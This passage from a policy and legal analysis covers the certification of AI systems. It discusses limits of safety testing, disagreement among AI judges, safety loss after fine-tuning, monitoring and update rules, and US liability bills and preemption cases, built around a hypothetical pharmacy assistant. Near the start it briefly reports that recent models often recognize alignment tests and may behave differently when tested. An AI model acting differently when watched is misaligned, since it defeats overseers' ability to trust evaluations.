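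A certifier would face further difficulties. The study used ChatGPT conversations and left out traffic from businesses that build on OpenAI's models, as the pharmacy's developer might. An outside certifier may also lack access to a company's private logs. When Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of about 1.8 to about 2.4. The estimates are still useful, but a plaintiff's expert would have more to criticize. Recent models also often recognize alignment tests as tests, and may behave differently when they do.

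Even an accurate forecast covers only the hazards that someone thought to measure. The calculator behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1, and nobody had been tracking it. The researchers say that an automated search of replayed conversations would have found it before release, but they showed this afterward and for one fairly common fault. The Center for Democracy and Technology notes more broadly that it is hard to foresee how people will use or misuse AI systems in different settings. A certifier of the pharmacy assistant might test thousands of typed questions about adult doses and never consider a parent who uploads a photo of a child's pill bottle.

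### Evaluators often disagree about the same answers

A certifier with thousands of answers to score will often use another AI model, given written instructions, to decide which ones are dangerous. The choice of model and instructions can affect the result more than the choice of test questions.

In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied five popular sets of safety tests, or benchmarks, all based on the usage policies of major AI companies. They ran 13 open models on each set of questions and scored every answer with all five scoring methods. On one set of questions, the share of answers rated unsafe ranged from 12 percent to 97 percent, depending on the method. The strictest method counted almost any answer as unsafe, while the most lenient required specific harmful details.

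Most methods could identify the safest and least safe models, and they ranked models similarly on fraud and adult content, but they agreed much less on privacy, hate and political campaigning. Rankings varied most for models that developers had adapted to a particular field, and one finance model's position varied across nine places in a ranking of 13. A pharmacy assistant may well be a model adapted in this way.

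*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) found a smaller but still important effect. Its four AI judges agreed with each other 88 percent of the time on average, but the choice of judge changed the share of a model's answers counted as appropriate by up to about 20 percentage points. GPT-5.5 moved from third place to second when it was the only judge of its own answers.

Repeatable results don't solve this problem. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) covers 2,160 test episodes with AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. The benchmark's built-in scoring and an AI judge reached the same verdict on only 56.2 percent of the episodes. When the judge scored an episode a second time, it repeated its verdict 98.2 percent of the time. A certifier that checked only the judge's consistency would have missed its disagreement with the benchmark's scoring.

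A safety test can also measure something other than what its name suggests. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks on the same subject often ranked the models differently. They don't conclude that the benchmarks are bad, because a concept like bias may have several parts that vary separately. But model rankings on one widely reported bias test matched those on reasoning tests more closely than those on other bias tests. A certificate that relied on that bias test might mostly reward good reasoning.

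Some of this disagreement comes from vague standards. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which three leading AI models graded 5,000 responses against OpenAI's published rules for model behavior. Any two graders agreed on between 68 and 77 percent of the responses, depending on the pair. Most disagreements came from different readings of the rules rather than mistakes.

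The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, opposed California's SB 813 partly because audit methods are still developing and differ by system, risk and setting. It argued that designating certifiers now could favor particular methods too early. Its members are among the companies that would face audits, but the evidence on scoring supports its description of the field. That doesn't mean states must wait, since a certifier can publish its scoring method and pass mark and report how the result changes under a second method.

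Litigants will probably raise the issue anyway. If the certifier kept version 4.0's answers, the patient's expert could rescore them by a stricter method and tell the jury that the assistant would have failed.

### Updates and fine-tuning

The patient in the pharmacy case used version 4.1, which nobody had tested. Developers often adapt a general model by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a smaller set of examples. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) warn in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that fine-tuning can remove a model's safety behavior even when the examples contain nothing harmful, and that most well-intentioned developers are probably unaware of this risk. They also found that seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup produced surprisingly different safety scores.

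A later paper, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), reports that fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model safer or less safe, depending on the benchmark and the evaluator. It also gives a reason why a retest might mislead. A model fine-tuned to give yes-or-no answers may lose some of its ability to write coherent longer ones, so a standard set of open-ended safety questions may no longer be a valid test of it.

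Ordinary quality checks may not reveal a loss of safety. *SPQR* (2025), which appears to concern image generators, reports that harmful output could return after harmless fine-tuning while output quality stayed the same or improved. The pharmacy's developer could likewise have found version 4.1 faster, more fluent and more popular with customers, and taken this as a sign that the update had gone well.

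Behavior can also change without a new version. In the OpenAI study, the frequency of the typical misbehavior varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next. Changes to the standing instructions that OpenAI gives its models may partly explain this. If a small developer builds on another company's model, that company may also change the model.

### New tools and permissions

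Many deployers run a model inside software that gives it instructions, divides up its work or connects it to other systems. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, first directly and then inside three common software setups, producing 60,112 scored answers. Two of the setups lowered the average safety score by less than one percentage point. The third, which split each question among several copies of the model and combined their answers, lowered it by 7.3 points.

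Part of that drop may be a measurement artifact, because the splitting step often removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions. Gringras found that changing the question format alone moved scores by about 5 to 20 points. The average also hid large differences between models. On questions that test whether a model tells users what they want to hear, the third arrangement lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. He concludes that evaluators need to test each configuration separately and that no one should base a release decision on a single overall safety score. A pass-or-fail certificate can hide differences between configurations in much the same way.

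A model tested without added guidance can look safe partly because it can't do much. *ClawsBench* (2026) tested six models on office work in simulated workplaces. Without added guidance, the models completed at most 8 percent of the tasks. With instructions on using the tools and a further general instruction, they completed 39 to 63 percent. The tool instructions raised the rate of unsafe actions, and the general instruction counteracted the increase.

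If the pharmacy chain let its assistant change refill instructions as well as answer questions, a wrong dose could end up on the bottle's label. The developer's certificate would be weak evidence for the chain, because the chain would have created a system that nobody had tested.

### How to keep a certificate accurate

Several proposals would narrow these gaps. The most detailed, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), warns that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. It recommends matching the frequency of checks to the speed of change. Auditors would examine a company's governance once or twice a year, review new releases and serious incidents as they occur, and use automated monitoring for behavior that can change daily.

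**Certificates tied to a version.** Brundage and colleagues propose that each certificate specify the model version, safety settings and form of deployment it covers, and which changes require a new review. This stops anyone from presenting a certificate for version 4.0 as proof that version 4.1 is safe. If the certificate also lists the assistant's tools and permissions, it likewise doesn't cover any that the deployer adds. But these limits provide no evidence about the new version. A developer that updates every week would almost never hold a valid certificate unless small changes were exempt, and the field has not agreed on which changes are small.

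**Expiry dates** help with gradual changes that happen without a new release, such as new habits among users or a standard falling behind medical knowledge, but they do little about sudden changes. The patient was hurt three weeks after the update, when a one-year certificate could still have been in force.

**Continuous monitoring** does the most to close the gap in sample size, because real use supplies far more cases than a certifier could write. If a system has 10 million uses a day and the developer checks a random 1 percent, it reviews 100,000 a day. Thirty days without a failure would support a failure rate below about 1 in 1 million. If an update introduced a fault that affected 1 in 10,000 answers, about ten examples would appear in the first day's sample. Monitoring also covers real questions and any tools the deployer has added. However, it finds a dangerous answer only after someone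 has received it, and the scorer may make the same mistakes as the one in the original test.

Monitoring could also help courts judge the tests themselves. Williams and colleagues propose that developers state the expected rate of each misbehavior before release and publish the observed rate afterward. After a few releases, a judge could see how accurate a developer's earlier forecasts were.

**Duties to report new hazards** address dangers that the standard left out. If pharmacists had complained that the assistant confused weekly and daily doses, the developer would have to tell the certifier, which could add the problem to its tests and recheck other certified assistants. Because a report is also evidence of what the developer knew, developers may stay silent unless the duty carries a penalty, such as revocation of the certificate. Some AI bills address revocation.

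The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, already approves some changes to AI devices in advance. Under its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer seeking permission to sell an AI device can include a plan that describes the changes it intends to make later, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews this plan with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each one. The guidance also explains when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

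A private certifier could borrow the idea. Its plan for the pharmacy assistant might allow updates with new drug information if the developer repeats the 3,000 dosing questions and gets no dangerous answers. Under that plan, the developer would have had to test version 4.1 before releasing it. But a plan like this covers only updates that the developer can foresee and describe, so it would not cover an unplanned refill tool or an unannounced change by the supplier of the underlying model.

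The FDA is still considering how to handle that last problem. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which writes text or makes images. According to FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The agency asks how manufacturers should detect and evaluate changes to other companies' models, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The options for approving updates range from records in the manufacturer's own files to FDA authorization before each change.

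The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterward. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, writes that the agency has been reluctant to do so in practice. She also criticizes the paper for not explaining how manufacturers should set pass marks for devices whose answers vary. This problem limits all five remedies, because a retest, a monitor or a change plan is useful only after someone has decided which answers count as failures.

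## What legal protection have lawmakers offered to developers of certified AI?

A legislature can order courts to give a certificate great weight even if it poorly predicts how an AI system will behave in ordinary use. Since 2025, American lawmakers have proposed protections of nearly every strength for developers of certified AI, from letting a jury consider the certificate as evidence to barring the claim almost entirely. Other bills would make AI developers easier to sue. California lawmakers first proposed one of the strongest forms of protection, but the state's law on independent AI verification organizations, the first of its kind, provides the weakest.

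### Five degrees of protection

To compare the options, suppose the certifier had tested version 4.1 of the pharmacy assistant and passed it, so that the only dispute is how much the certificate counts. The patient sues the developer for negligence. Under every option, the patient must still prove causation and damage.

| Form of protection | What the developer must prove | What the patient must prove about the developer's conduct |
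|---|---|---|
| Admissible evidence | Nothing; it may show the jury the certificate | That it was probably careless |
| Presumption that yields to contrary evidence | That the assistant held a valid certificate | The same, after first bringing some evidence of carelessness |
| Presumption that yields only to clear and convincing evidence | That the assistant held a valid certificate | That it was very probably careless or, in some bills, did something worse |
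| Affirmative defense | That the assistant held a valid certificate | That an exception applies, such as intentional misconduct |
| Immunity | That it met the conditions for immunity | That an exception applies, if the law has any |

A presumption that gives way to contrary evidence helps a developer mainly against a badly prepared opponent. In California, once the patient offers such evidence, the jury decides as if the presumption had never existed. Testimony from one expert that a careful developer would have checked each answer against the prescription on file would probably be enough.

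Clear and convincing evidence must do more than make a fact more likely true than not. Ohio's supreme court described it in *Cross v. Ledford* (1954) as proof that produces "a firm belief or conviction." A patient whose evidence made carelessness about 60 percent likely would win under the usual standard but lose under this one.

An affirmative defense would defeat the patient's claim even if the patient conclusively proved that the developer was careless. The developer has to prove the defense, but can do so just by producing the certificate and showing that it was in force.

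Immunity works in much the same way, and a defendant usually raises it as a defense too, but it tends to be broader. A judge can often apply it early, which saves the developer the cost of discovery and a trial. A protection's name is not a reliable guide to its strength, however. Ohio's bill uses the word "presumption" for a rule that comes close to immunity for ordinary carelessness.

### California's SB 813, from affirmative defense to evidence

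State Senator Jerry McNerney wrote SB 813, and Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, sponsored it. Under the first version, the state attorney general would have designated the certifiers, which the bill called "multistakeholder regulatory organizations." Under the text of March 26, 2025, a certificate in force at the time of the injury would have been an affirmative defense to claims for personal injury and property damage, with an exception only for intentional misconduct.

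The staff analysis for the bill's first hearing, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), called this "near total immunity." It noted that the defense was not limited to developers. In its example, a company buys a certified driving system for its fleet, notices serious safety problems, and sends the vehicles out anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not recover from the company or the developer, and the certifier's only penalty would be the loss of its designation. The staff also argued that a deployer would have a reason not to look for dangers, since a company unaware of them could hardly have intended the harm.

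Several groups pressed the committee to remove the defense:

- Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents lawyers for injured people, argued that courts already let a defendant show that it met a good standard. If the certifier's standard was poor, the group saw no reason for injured people to lose their claims because of it.
- The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, the Children's Advocacy Institute and TechEquity warned that the bill would protect a developer that recklessly cut corners. They imagined a certified armed drone that shoots down an airliner by mistake. The developer would keep its defense even if the certifier had already begun to withdraw the certificate.

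Business groups also opposed the bill, although it would have shielded many of their members. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to undefined terms such as "heightened care" and doubted that the attorney general's office had the technical expertise to choose certifiers. TechNet, a technology trade group, preferred established standards bodies and wanted more industry involvement. The supporters listed in the analysis were Fathom and 21 individuals, among them AI academics and civil society experts. Fathom had proposed the defense, and the staff noted that it hoped to become a certifier itself.

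McNerney agreed to replace the affirmative defense with a rebuttable presumption of due care. The patient could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contradicted it. The new wording also protected only the developer, so the pharmacy chain could no longer rely on the developer's certificate. The committee then approved the bill 10 to 0.

Both versions required certifiers to specify which updates needed a new certificate. Suppose the certifier's rules in the pharmacy case treated version 4.1 as a minor update, so the old certificate still applied. Under the March text, the patient would have lost against both the developer and the pharmacy unless one of them had acted intentionally. Under the April amendment, the patient's expert could have rebutted the presumption with brief testimony, and the claim against the pharmacy would have proceeded as usual.

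The California Senate Committee on Appropriations held even the weaker version of the bill in committee on May 23, 2025, according to Plural Policy, a legislative tracking service. The committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) warned of costs to the attorney general's office and the courts. It suggested that the presumption might encourage people to file lawsuits they otherwise would not have, which is hard to follow because a presumption in the developer's favor makes suing less attractive.

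Fathom prepared a new version for 2026. Its co-founder Andrew Freedman said it would change the type of legal protection companies received, with input from a variety of groups, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight*. He still described an exchange in which companies would accept a higher standard of care and get "a system of less risk than the industry standard."

By January 2026, the bill no longer offered developers legal protection in exchange for certification. The Senate's floor analysis of the new text describes a state commission that would designate independent verification organizations (IVOs), but no presumption in lawsuits. TechNet, which had opposed the bill when it included that protection, now complained that it lacked clear incentives. The Senate passed it 31 to 7.

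The argument in the Assembly was mostly about who would write the standards, a job the June 2026 version of the bill gave to a seven-member commission. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the Chamber of Commerce doubted that seven people could have the expertise to set standards for health care, finance, transportation and every other field that uses AI. Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, supported the bill on the condition that legislative leaders appoint some of the members. The committee also listed a provision stating that failing to meet a standard would not by itself make a company liable.

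On August 24, lawmakers removed the commission and its standards. The Business Software Alliance welcomed that change, but the next day it criticized another provision, which directs courts to treat an audit as relevant to a lawsuit. The Assembly passed the final text 67 to 6 on August 30, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*, and the Senate agreed the same day with no votes against. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 9.

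The result is close to what Consumer Attorneys of California argued for at the first hearing. In the text GovBuddy reproduces, an audit under a standard "identified under this chapter" is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm from AI.

The provision covers the fact that someone performed an audit in accordance with a standard, whatever the result, so the patient could also cite a damaging audit. It applies to lawsuits over the development, modification or use of an AI system, so it covers the pharmacy as well as the developer. It makes the audit relevant to "the action" as a whole, without separating negligence from product liability. A developer could argue that this goes beyond *Kim v. Toyota*, under which trial judges first check whether such evidence bears on the product's design. The patient would answer that judges can still exclude relevant evidence as misleading.

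The Business Software Alliance objected that the provision could make voluntary audits compulsory in practice, because companies would buy them in case of a lawsuit. It wanted a guarantee that the absence of an audit could not, by itself, prove negligence. The law guarantees this only for failure to comply with a standard. The patient can still make the *T.J. Hooper* argument about a skipped audit if there is other evidence of carelessness.

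The provision has little effect for now. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to publish its criteria for IVOs. The Business Software Alliance pointed out that the bill never explains how a standard becomes an "identified" one. If the pharmacy's developer went to trial before the agency published its criteria, its certificate would count as ordinary evidence under the older cases.

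### Ohio's HB 628 and the careful liar's opposite, the careless truth-teller

Ohio's bill keeps the bargain that California dropped. Under the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, which Representative Mathews introduced with four cosponsors, the attorney general would license IVOs to verify AI systems for particular risks. Verification would be voluntary. In a lawsuit over personal injury or property damage, a court would apply a "rebuttable presumption against liability" if three conditions were met:

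1. A licensed IVO's verification of the system was in force at the time of the injury.
2. The injury arose from a risk that the IVO was licensed to verify and had in fact verified.
3. If the license covered only a particular market, the system belonged to that market.

The second condition is a sensible limit. If an IVO had verified only that the pharmacy assistant resists hackers, the developer would not be protected in a case about a wrong dose.

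Once the presumption applies, however, it is very hard to defeat. The patient must show by clear and convincing evidence that the defendant did at least one of the following:

- engaged in intentional, willful or reckless misconduct
- obtained the verification through material misrepresentations or omissions
- failed to keep to what it had told the IVO
- failed a condition on which the verification expressly depended
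- failed to disclose newly identified risks, known weaknesses in its safeguards, material changes to the system's risks, or other required information
- failed to carry out a correction that the IVO had prescribed

The patient must also show, by the same standard, that this conduct was a proximate cause of the injury.

The exceptions do not cover ordinary carelessness. Suppose the IVO had verified version 4.1, and the developer had answered every question honestly, kept its promises and made every correction the IVO prescribed. But its engineers had never thought to check doses against the prescription on file, although competitors did so routinely. Even if the patient proved this with internal emails, three experts and the engineers' own testimony, the developer would keep the presumption against liability. A product liability claim would also fail, even if the design was defective, because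 the presumption covers liability of any kind and the exceptions concern only the defendant's conduct.

The patient's best argument would be recklessness, which Ohio's supreme court has defined as conscious disregard of, or indifference to, a known or obvious risk. The patient might argue that the danger of daily methotrexate was obvious. The developer would reply that an independent expert body had examined and approved the assistant, which makes it difficult to prove indifference to the point of firm conviction.

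The duties to the IVO do help the patient in other versions of the story. Suppose again that a product manager declined to add the check against the prescription on file. If the IVO had prescribed that check, the developer would lose the presumption, because the check would almost certainly have prevented the overdose. If the IVO had only recommended it, the developer might keep the presumption. Much would depend on how the IVO's staff worded their reports.

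In the original case, where nobody tested version 4.1, the developer would first have to persuade the court that the verification still covered that version. HB 628 largely leaves the question of coverage after an update to each IVO, whose plan must set out what developers have to report when they modify a system. If the developer reported the update and the IVO let the verification stand, the developer would probably be protected. If the developer had promised to retest after every update, the broken promise would be on the list, but the patient would still have to prove causation.

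The answer to that question could depend on the higher standard. If a fault affected one in 1,000 answers, a repeat test would have had an 86 percent chance of exposing it, which might well be enough to produce a firm belief. If it affected one in 2,000, the chance would fall to about 63 percent. With that evidence, a patient could win an ordinary negligence case but would probably lose under HB 628.

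The bill protects deployers most, because the presumption covers them as well as developers and five of the six exceptions mainly concern dealings with the IVO. In practice, a pharmacy chain that never dealt with the IVO could lose its protection only through intentional, willful or reckless misconduct. If its pharmacists heard a few complaints about strange answers from the AI and nobody followed up, that would probably be carelessness rather than recklessness.

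HB 628 does provide for consequences outside the lawsuit. The attorney general must revoke an IVO's license if a system it verified causes a material harm of the type the IVO was meant to prevent, but may first give the IVO a chance to fix the problem. IVOs must withdraw verification from developers that don't cooperate with monitoring. These measures could protect later patients, but they would not restore the claim of a patient hurt while the verification was in force.

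Ohio had not enacted its bill by September 2026, when McNerney's office described SB 813 as the first law of its kind. Bills expire if Ohio's legislature does not pass them before its two-year term ends at the turn of the year.

Other governments have taken up the idea of IVOs without clearly adopting the protection, as Virginia did with its licensing study. In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act in June 2026. According to the California Assembly committee, the draft would have a federal center license IVOs and would require large frontier developers to hire one twice a year to check their compliance. The center could refer problems to the attorney general. This use of IVOs is closer to Illinois's compulsory audits than to Ohio's voluntary bargain.

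### Texas and Colorado: credit for following a risk framework

Some laws protect developers that follow a recognized method of managing risk, without requiring an outside certifier. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, prohibits a few practices, such as building an AI system with the intent to encourage self-harm or crime. A company that violates the act has a defense if it discovers the violation itself in one of several ways, including through its own testing. Discovery through internal review also counts if the company substantially complies with the generative AI guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, or with another recognized framework.

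Only the Texas attorney general can enforce the act, so the defense applies to state penalties and does not affect a patient's claim for damages. An unintended wrong dose would not violate the act anyway.

Colorado's 2024 act dealt with discrimination in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and health care. As passed, it presumed that a developer that complied with its requirements had used reasonable care. It also offered an affirmative defense to a company that found and fixed a violation while following NIST's risk framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable standard. Both protections applied only to enforcement by the attorney general, and the act expressly did not affect other legal claims. In 2025 the legislature postponed the act's start from February 1 to June 30, 2026, to give itself time to rework it.

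A developer that advertised its "Colorado safe harbor" or "Texas safe harbor" would therefore offer little reassurance to a company worried about injury lawsuits. Its compliance with NIST's framework could still help as ordinary evidence of care, but it would have the same weakness as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

### Immunity in return for disclosure: the RISE Act

The strongest federal proposal asks for disclosure where the California and Ohio bills ask for certification. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced it in 2025 as S. 2081. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, would make a developer immune from civil liability for an AI product's errors when a "learned professional," such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product to serve a client. To qualify, the developer must do three things:

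- publish a model card, a technical document covering training data, test methods, performance, intended uses and risks
- publish the model specification, meaning the instructions that shape the product's behavior, with redactions only for trade secrets unrelated to safety
- give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations and failures, and of the uses it suits

The immunity does not cover recklessness, willful misconduct, fraud or knowing misrepresentation. It would displace state law on anything it does cover, so a state could not preserve the injured client's claim against the developer.

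The RISE Act is based on the idea that the professional using an AI tool is best placed to prevent a mistake. A doctor who knows a tool's weaknesses can check its answers, and remains liable to the patient for poor professional judgment. That reasoning fails when no professional stands between the AI system and the person who gets hurt. The pharmacy's patient typed a question into an app and got an answer directly, so the Act would not protect the developer.

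A pharmacist might instead ask the same assistant about methotrexate, trust the answer and pass it on to the patient. If the developer has published its documents, the patient can then sue only the pharmacist and the chain, even if the developer was careless. The patient might still recover in full, because the chain has money and a pharmacist who repeats a well-known fatal error has a weak defense. But the developer would pay nothing unless the chain could recover from it under a contract.

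The provision on updates could also work in the developer's favor. A developer loses its immunity if it fails to revise its documents within 30 days of releasing a new version, or of discovering a serious new type of failure, and the omission causes harm after the deadline. The patient was hurt three weeks after version 4.1 came out, when the developer would still have had more than a week to update its documents.

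The act's planned starting date, December 1, 2025, passed without Congress enacting it.

### Bills that would make developers easier to sue

The AI LEAD Act, a bill by Senators Durbin and Hawley, would classify AI systems as products and expose developers to lawsuits rather than protect them. *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the senators' summary, lists claims for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express promise about the product, and a defective or unreasonably dangerous product. The U.S. attorney general, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals could sue in federal court.

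The ways of proving a design defect are also broad. A claimant could show, as is usual, that a reasonable alternative design existed, or argue that the design was "manifestly unreasonable," a phrase the bill does not define, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. The law firm adds that a jury could, in some circumstances, infer a design defect from what happened.

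For the pharmacy's patient, the act would end the argument over whether the assistant is a product. If the developer were bankrupt, the patient could hold the pharmacy chain liable in its place, which would help in a state like California, where pharmacies have escaped strict liability for the drugs they dispense. The chain could then try to recover from the developer. A clause in the app's terms of use that waived the patient's rights would be unenforceable. The patient would have four years to sue after discovering the harm and its cause.

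The sponsors' summary of the AI LEAD Act lists no defense for certified systems, so a certificate would presumably remain evidence of whether the design was reasonable. The act would override conflicting state law but let states adopt stronger protections for claimants. If both the act and Ohio's HB 628 became law, Ohio's presumption would probably not defeat a federal claim, because a state-law protection for developers conflicts with a federal right to sue them.

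The act would cover any lawsuit filed after its enactment, even if the injury happened earlier. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* notes that this raises concerns about fairness and due process. A developer that relied on existing law when it released a system could face a claim that did not exist at the time.

Newer proposals mostly respond to AI agents. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that after the hacking incidents of 2026, Hawley joined Senator Chris Murphy in a bill that would make the operators and developers of AI agents liable for hacking, with both civil and criminal penalties. On October 7, Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers,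 according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Her announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, says the draft addresses harm caused by developers' agents. The draft might not cover an assistant that only answers questions, but would more likely cover one that could change a patient's refill instructions.

Two Senate drafts would write a duty of care into federal law. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), the Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn, would require developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm. It would also override some state AI rules while allowing states to offer stronger protections. The other draft emerged from Senate negotiations in September 2026. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), it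 combined a duty of care with a government power to block unsafe models, and it would also override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, such an override could displace many state laws, including California's new rule on audits.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, has drafted a model state bill that would treat frontier AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers, unless a third party had substantially altered the model. Under such a law, if the pharmacy's developer had built its assistant on a large company's model, the patient could try to sue the large company as a manufacturer. The company would argue that the small developer's fine-tuning had substantially altered the model.

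Another model bill from the Future of Life Institute would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove a defect. A developer that released a model's weights, the files that let anyone run it, would remain liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes. Deployers, end users and universities would be exempt. The bill would leave the pharmacy case to ordinary law, because one patient's overdose falls far short of what it treats as a catastrophe.

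With federal legislation moving slowly, suing under existing law is one of the main options for most injured people, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). The federal bills and drafts described here will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on January 3, 2027. The RISE Act and the AI LEAD Act will also need new lead sponsors, because Lummis and Durbin are leaving the Senate. Democrats, who won both chambers in November, are preparing bills on independent testing and company liability for the next Congress, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

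## When has federal approval of a product barred lawsuits over it?

Ohio's bill would protect the developer of a certified AI system by changing Ohio law. Congress can do more, because a valid federal law preempts, or overrides, conflicting state law, including the law under which injured people sue. Preemption has gone furthest with medical devices, where a patient hurt by the design of a device with full FDA approval usually cannot sue the manufacturer in any state. Makers of brand-name drugs get much less protection from FDA approval, and carmakers usually get little from meeting federal safety standards. The reasons for these differences suggest that a private AI certificate would not preempt an injury claim, and that most injury claims would survive the main AI bills before Congress.

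### How federal law displaces an injury claim

Preemption is express when Congress states in a law which state rules the law overrides. It is implied when Congress wrote no such clause but a state rule conflicts with federal law, either because a company cannot obey both or because the state rule obstructs something that Congress or a federal agency was trying to achieve.

A verdict in an injury lawsuit can act like a state regulation, because manufacturers must meet the standard it sets to avoid paying damages. Justice Stephen Breyer illustrated this in 1996 with a hearing aid. If a federal regulation required a 2-inch wire in the device and a state regulation required a 1-inch wire, the federal regulation would override the state one. Breyer saw no reason to treat a jury differently if it held the manufacturer negligent for using a wire longer than 1 inch. Most of the Supreme Court has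 accepted this reasoning, so whether federal law bars a lawsuit depends heavily on whether Congress barred state "requirements" or used a narrower word.

### Medical devices: clearance and full approval

Congress gave the FDA broad power over medical devices in 1976, after a contraceptive called the Dalkon Shield injured many women. The law's express preemption clause bars states from imposing a requirement on a device that relates to its safety or effectiveness and is "different from, or in addition to" a federal requirement for that device.

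New medical devices mostly reach the market in one of two ways. Under premarket approval, the manufacturer of a high-risk device must give the FDA reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective. Under the quicker route, 510(k) clearance, the manufacturer need only show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The Supreme Court has considered how each route affects injury claims.

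*Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) concerned clearance. Lora Lohr's Medtronic pacemaker failed in 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor thought the likely cause was a defect in the lead, the wire connecting the pacemaker to her heart. The FDA had cleared the lead in 1982 as equivalent to older ones, and had told Medtronic not to treat this as an endorsement of the lead's safety. Medtronic argued that the 1976 law barred her lawsuit.

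The Court let all her claims proceed. The Justices were unanimous on the design claim, because the FDA had never required Medtronic to use any particular design. The FDA had compared the lead with older leads, which might themselves have been dangerous. The Court noted that the agency spent an average of 20 hours on a clearance and 1,200 hours on a full approval. By a vote of 5 to 4, the Court also allowed claims over manufacturing and warnings. Federal rules covered those subjects, but they applied to nearly all devices and were too general to displace state law.

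*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a device with full federal approval. In 1996 a Medtronic balloon catheter burst while a doctor was using it to widen Charles Riegel's blocked coronary artery. Riegel went on life support and needed bypass surgery. The label warned against using the catheter in arteries as calcified as his and against inflating it beyond 8 atmospheres of pressure. The doctor had inflated it to 10. Riegel and his wife claimed that Medtronic had designed, made and labeled the catheter carelessly.

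The Court ruled against them 8 to 1. The FDA had weighed this catheter's benefits against its risks and approved its design, manufacturing process and label. After that, Medtronic needed the agency's permission for any change affecting safety. The Court treated these conditions as federal requirements for the device, and held that a jury applying New York law would be adding to them.

Justice Antonin Scalia also made the practical argument that a jury sees the person a device hurt but not the patients it helped, whereas the FDA has to consider both. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the only dissenter, doubted that Congress, reacting to the Dalkon Shield, had meant to take away injured patients' claims. Some members of Congress introduced bills to reverse *Riegel*, but none passed.

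Few devices receive the stronger protection. In 2005, according to the Court, the FDA cleared 3,148 devices as equivalent to older ones and fully approved 32. However, a specific FDA regulation can also bar a claim. In *Papike v. Tambrands* (1997), a federal appeals court barred a claim over the box warnings for tampons that had not gone through full approval, because an FDA regulation prescribed what tampon makers had to say about toxic shock syndrome.

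These rules could also apply to the pharmacy's assistant if the FDA treated it as a medical device, as it does some software that advises patients on treatment. The great majority of AI devices the agency has authorized went through clearance. If the FDA cleared the assistant too, the patient could probably still argue that a safer design would have checked the dose against the prescription on file. If the FDA had fully approved the assistant without that check, *Riegel* would bar the argument.

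### What an injured patient can still claim

Full approval does not protect a manufacturer that breaks the FDA's rules. Under *Riegel*, a state may award damages for a violation of federal requirements, because the state duty then parallels the federal one without adding to it.

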